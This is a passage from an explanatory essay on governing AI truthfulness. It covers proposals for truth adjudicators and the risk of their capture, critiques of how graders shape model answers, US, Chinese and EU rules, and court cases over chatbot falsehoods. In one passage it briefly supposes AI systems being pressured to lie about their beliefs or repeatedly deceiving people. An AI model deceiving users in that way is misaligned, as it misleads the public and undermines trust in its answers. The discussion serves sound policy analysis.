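Governments and companies would have good reason to want to control any institution that rules on what is true. Evans and colleagues compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint friendly judges, who rule that an embarrassing claim is false. Later judges might follow that precedent or rely on AI systems the earlier judges had approved, so the ruling could outlast the government. A certifier under such control could do even more harm by approving only "brainwashed"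 systems.

Accepted views can also become entrenched without anyone intending it. In mid-2020, a public health agency might have hesitated to let a chatbot say that Covid-19 was airborne, because an adjudicator could have punished it for contradicting the accepted view. Another concern in the paper is that a standard for AI would in practice restrict human speech if everyone came to expect people to have their statements confirmed by an AI assistant.

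When the researchers took questions online in 2021, one reader asked whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper might put more pressure on AI systems to believe falsehoods, or to lie about what they believed. The researchers replied that some regulation was likely anyway if AI systems repeatedly deceived people, so it was worth working out early which kinds would do harm. They were not ready to recommend any specific regulation. The reader agreed that regulation was likely, but expected regulation inspired by the paper to be only slightly better, if at all.

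The paper proposes several safeguards. Rules should aim to prevent egregious untruths rather than make all systems agree, and adjudicators should base their rulings on evidence rather than precedent. A system should also be free to express almost any view with a suitable caveat. For example, it could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues would see a ban on expressing an opinion, even with heavy caveats, as a sign that a standard was going wrong.

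Caveats may not protect people from a very persuasive system. The paper suggests that a system could also be required to state the consensus whenever it makes a claim that contradicts it, but then somebody has to decide what the consensus is.

Another safeguard is to have several evaluators instead of one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. If a majority must agree to condemn a statement, the chance that captured evaluators can do so alone is less than 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single evaluator. But if a developer needs only one certificate and can choose where to get it, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one captured evaluator is available. So the benefit of having several evaluators depends on how their decisions are combined. It also depends on whether they are independent, and a government strong enough to capture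 one might capture all five.

### The people behind a model's answers

Even without political interference, somebody has to choose the texts and graders that shape a model's answers. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) examines how this worked for InstructGPT, a close relative of the first ChatGPT. Its training text came partly from Reddit, where different communities have very different ideas of what is true. OpenAI also trained it on requests from early users, who were probably mostly developers, hobbyists and entrepreneurs. Forty English-speaking workers then rated its answers. According to the article, workers in such jobs often have to rely on their own judgement when the instructions are vague.

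Munn and colleagues argue that the resulting model combines conflicting claims into confident statements that hide the disagreement. They conclude that truth in these systems is social as well as technical, and that no single technical definition can capture it.

The argument is strongest for disputes about values. If most of the forty workers thought insurers should pay for the woman's operation, the model might learn to state that as a fact. The choice of graders could also affect which trials a model treats as convincing evidence. Publishing who the graders are and choosing them from a wider range of people would help with both problems.

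But the argument doesn't show that truth is just whatever people agree on, and one of the article's own examples suggests it isn't. A model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It would be repeating its sources' mistake, but this is a mistake only because the Earth really does go round the Sun. Similarly, choosing different graders couldn't change what the woman's policy covers.

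Munn and colleagues also say that a model can't compare its statements with the world. This was a fair description of InstructGPT, but it is less true of systems that can search the web, run code or read instruments. They still recommend trying to make future models better judges of truth, by "enriching sociality" and "thickening 'reality'".

### What governments require

Governments have started to regulate the accuracy of AI systems, but their rules say little about how to judge it.

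| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, July 2025 | Language models bought by federal agencies must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral | How to test truthfulness, and who settles disputes about it |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Providers must take effective measures to make AI content more accurate and reliable, and must uphold "core socialist values" | How accurate the content must be, and what happens when the two duties conflict |
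| EU AI Act | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Whether ordinary false statements count as a systemic risk |

The American guidance for agencies is the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). At a minimum, sellers must provide a usage policy, a summary of how the model was developed or tested, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for scores on tests of honesty and accuracy, or for the built-in instructions on how the model should handle contradictory evidence.

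An agency can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a critical summary of the order, adds that the seller would then have to pay for removing the system. But the guidance sets no test of truth and creates no independent body to settle disputes. If an official thinks a model's answer about minimum wages is false and the seller disagrees, the agency, as the customer, decides first. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

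The order also takes a side in a political dispute. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that distort AI. An agency could still apply the order fairly, but companies selling AI to the government know which answers it is most likely to dislike. Evans and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the people who judge what is true also have political reasons to prefer certain answers.

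But the order covers only what the government buys, not what companies sell to the public, and it doesn't apply to national security systems. It also allows a model to express partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. Whether companies will change their public models to suit the government is an open question.

China's rules combine a duty to improve accuracy with political limits on what an AI system may say. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a sensitive subject breaks neither rule, so the refusals NewsGuard found in its audit of Chinese chatbots are a safe choice for their developers.

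In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found no general duty of this kind in EU law. Some duties apply to particular groups, such as scientists and advertisers. The AI Act requires accuracy from systems used for high-risk purposes such as hiring, but this requirement had not yet taken effect in late 2026. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is useful, but they still won't know whether its answers are true. The EU's product liability rules compensate for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help most misinformed people.

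### What courts have decided

Many early court cases about false AI statements concern defamation, which requires that the statement damaged somebody's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT told a user that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives two of the reasons. ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong, so the court thought a reasonable reader wouldn't take its answer as a statement of fact. The court also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, after an expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

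The court judged negligence by how careful the company had been, whereas under the 2021 proposal it depends on how an AI system's answer compares with those of similar systems. A very careful company could therefore pass the court's test and still fail the 2021 one.

A court in Munich took a different view of warnings. Google's AI summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. On 28 May 2026, the court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating the claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it.

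The court treated the accusations as Google's own statements because they did not appear on the linked pages. Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode’s incorrect* explains that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

The two courts apply different laws, but their disagreement about warnings matters for truthful AI in general. If a warning is enough to avoid liability, a company can advertise a chatbot as a source of answers and then defend itself by saying that nobody should have believed those answers. But companies have less reason to disclose their systems' limits if warnings give no legal protection. A sensible compromise might give more weight to a warning about a particular answer than to one that appears under every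 answer.

The largest American case is still going on. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google because he says its AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable at this stage, so the judge hasn't found Google liable.

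Part of Starbuck's evidence is alleged output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that this figure was unreliable because Starbuck himself claims that its AI produces falsehoods about him. The judge wouldn't assume so early in the case that all of the AI's output was false. Starbuck may also have to prove "actual malice", which means that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his theory for proving this. An AI system's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence unless someone can confirm it from the company's records.

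A customer who loses money because of a false answer needs a different kind of claim, since nobody has damaged her reputation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, though the airline's policy didn't allow this. A Canadian tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to compensate him. The insurer's customer would have a similar complaint if she paid for an operation that her policy covered. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it.

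The courts in these cases mostly had to decide who was responsible for a false statement, which is easier than deciding whether an operation works. None of the cases required a judge to settle a scientific or political controversy. Google doesn't claim that its AI's statements about Starbuck were true, and anyone could read Air Canada's fare policy.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Many false or misleading answers would never lead to a lawsuit. Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplifications or bias. If a chatbot slightly exaggerates the benefits of an operation to a million people, the public becomes less well informed, but probably no patient could prove that the exaggeration harmed her. Wachter and colleagues compare this harm to environmental damage, which also builds up gradually.

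They propose a legal duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to make their models more accurate, draw on varied and representative sources, and report publicly on how they did so. On especially contentious subjects, they would have to consult the people affected. No company or public body would be the sole judge of truth.

The best precedent that Wachter and colleagues found is a German case from 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people would still expect them to mean something. However, Google had to act only after someone reported a violation, and the businessman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. A duty to prevent small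 errors about operations or history would go much further.

The proposed duty would regulate how developers build and correct their models, whereas the adjudicators in the 2021 proposal would rule on individual statements. The duty would therefore make it harder for a government to censor a particular claim. But a developer could consult widely, publish long reports and still release a chatbot that was often wrong, so regulators would also need to test its answers. The proposed duty doesn't specify how many errors would be acceptable.

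Its emphasis on varied sources also suits some questions better than others. Several independent trials would help the woman judge whether the operation works, and hearing from patients, doctors and other customers would help her think about who should pay. But she needs only her current policy to find out whether she is covered.
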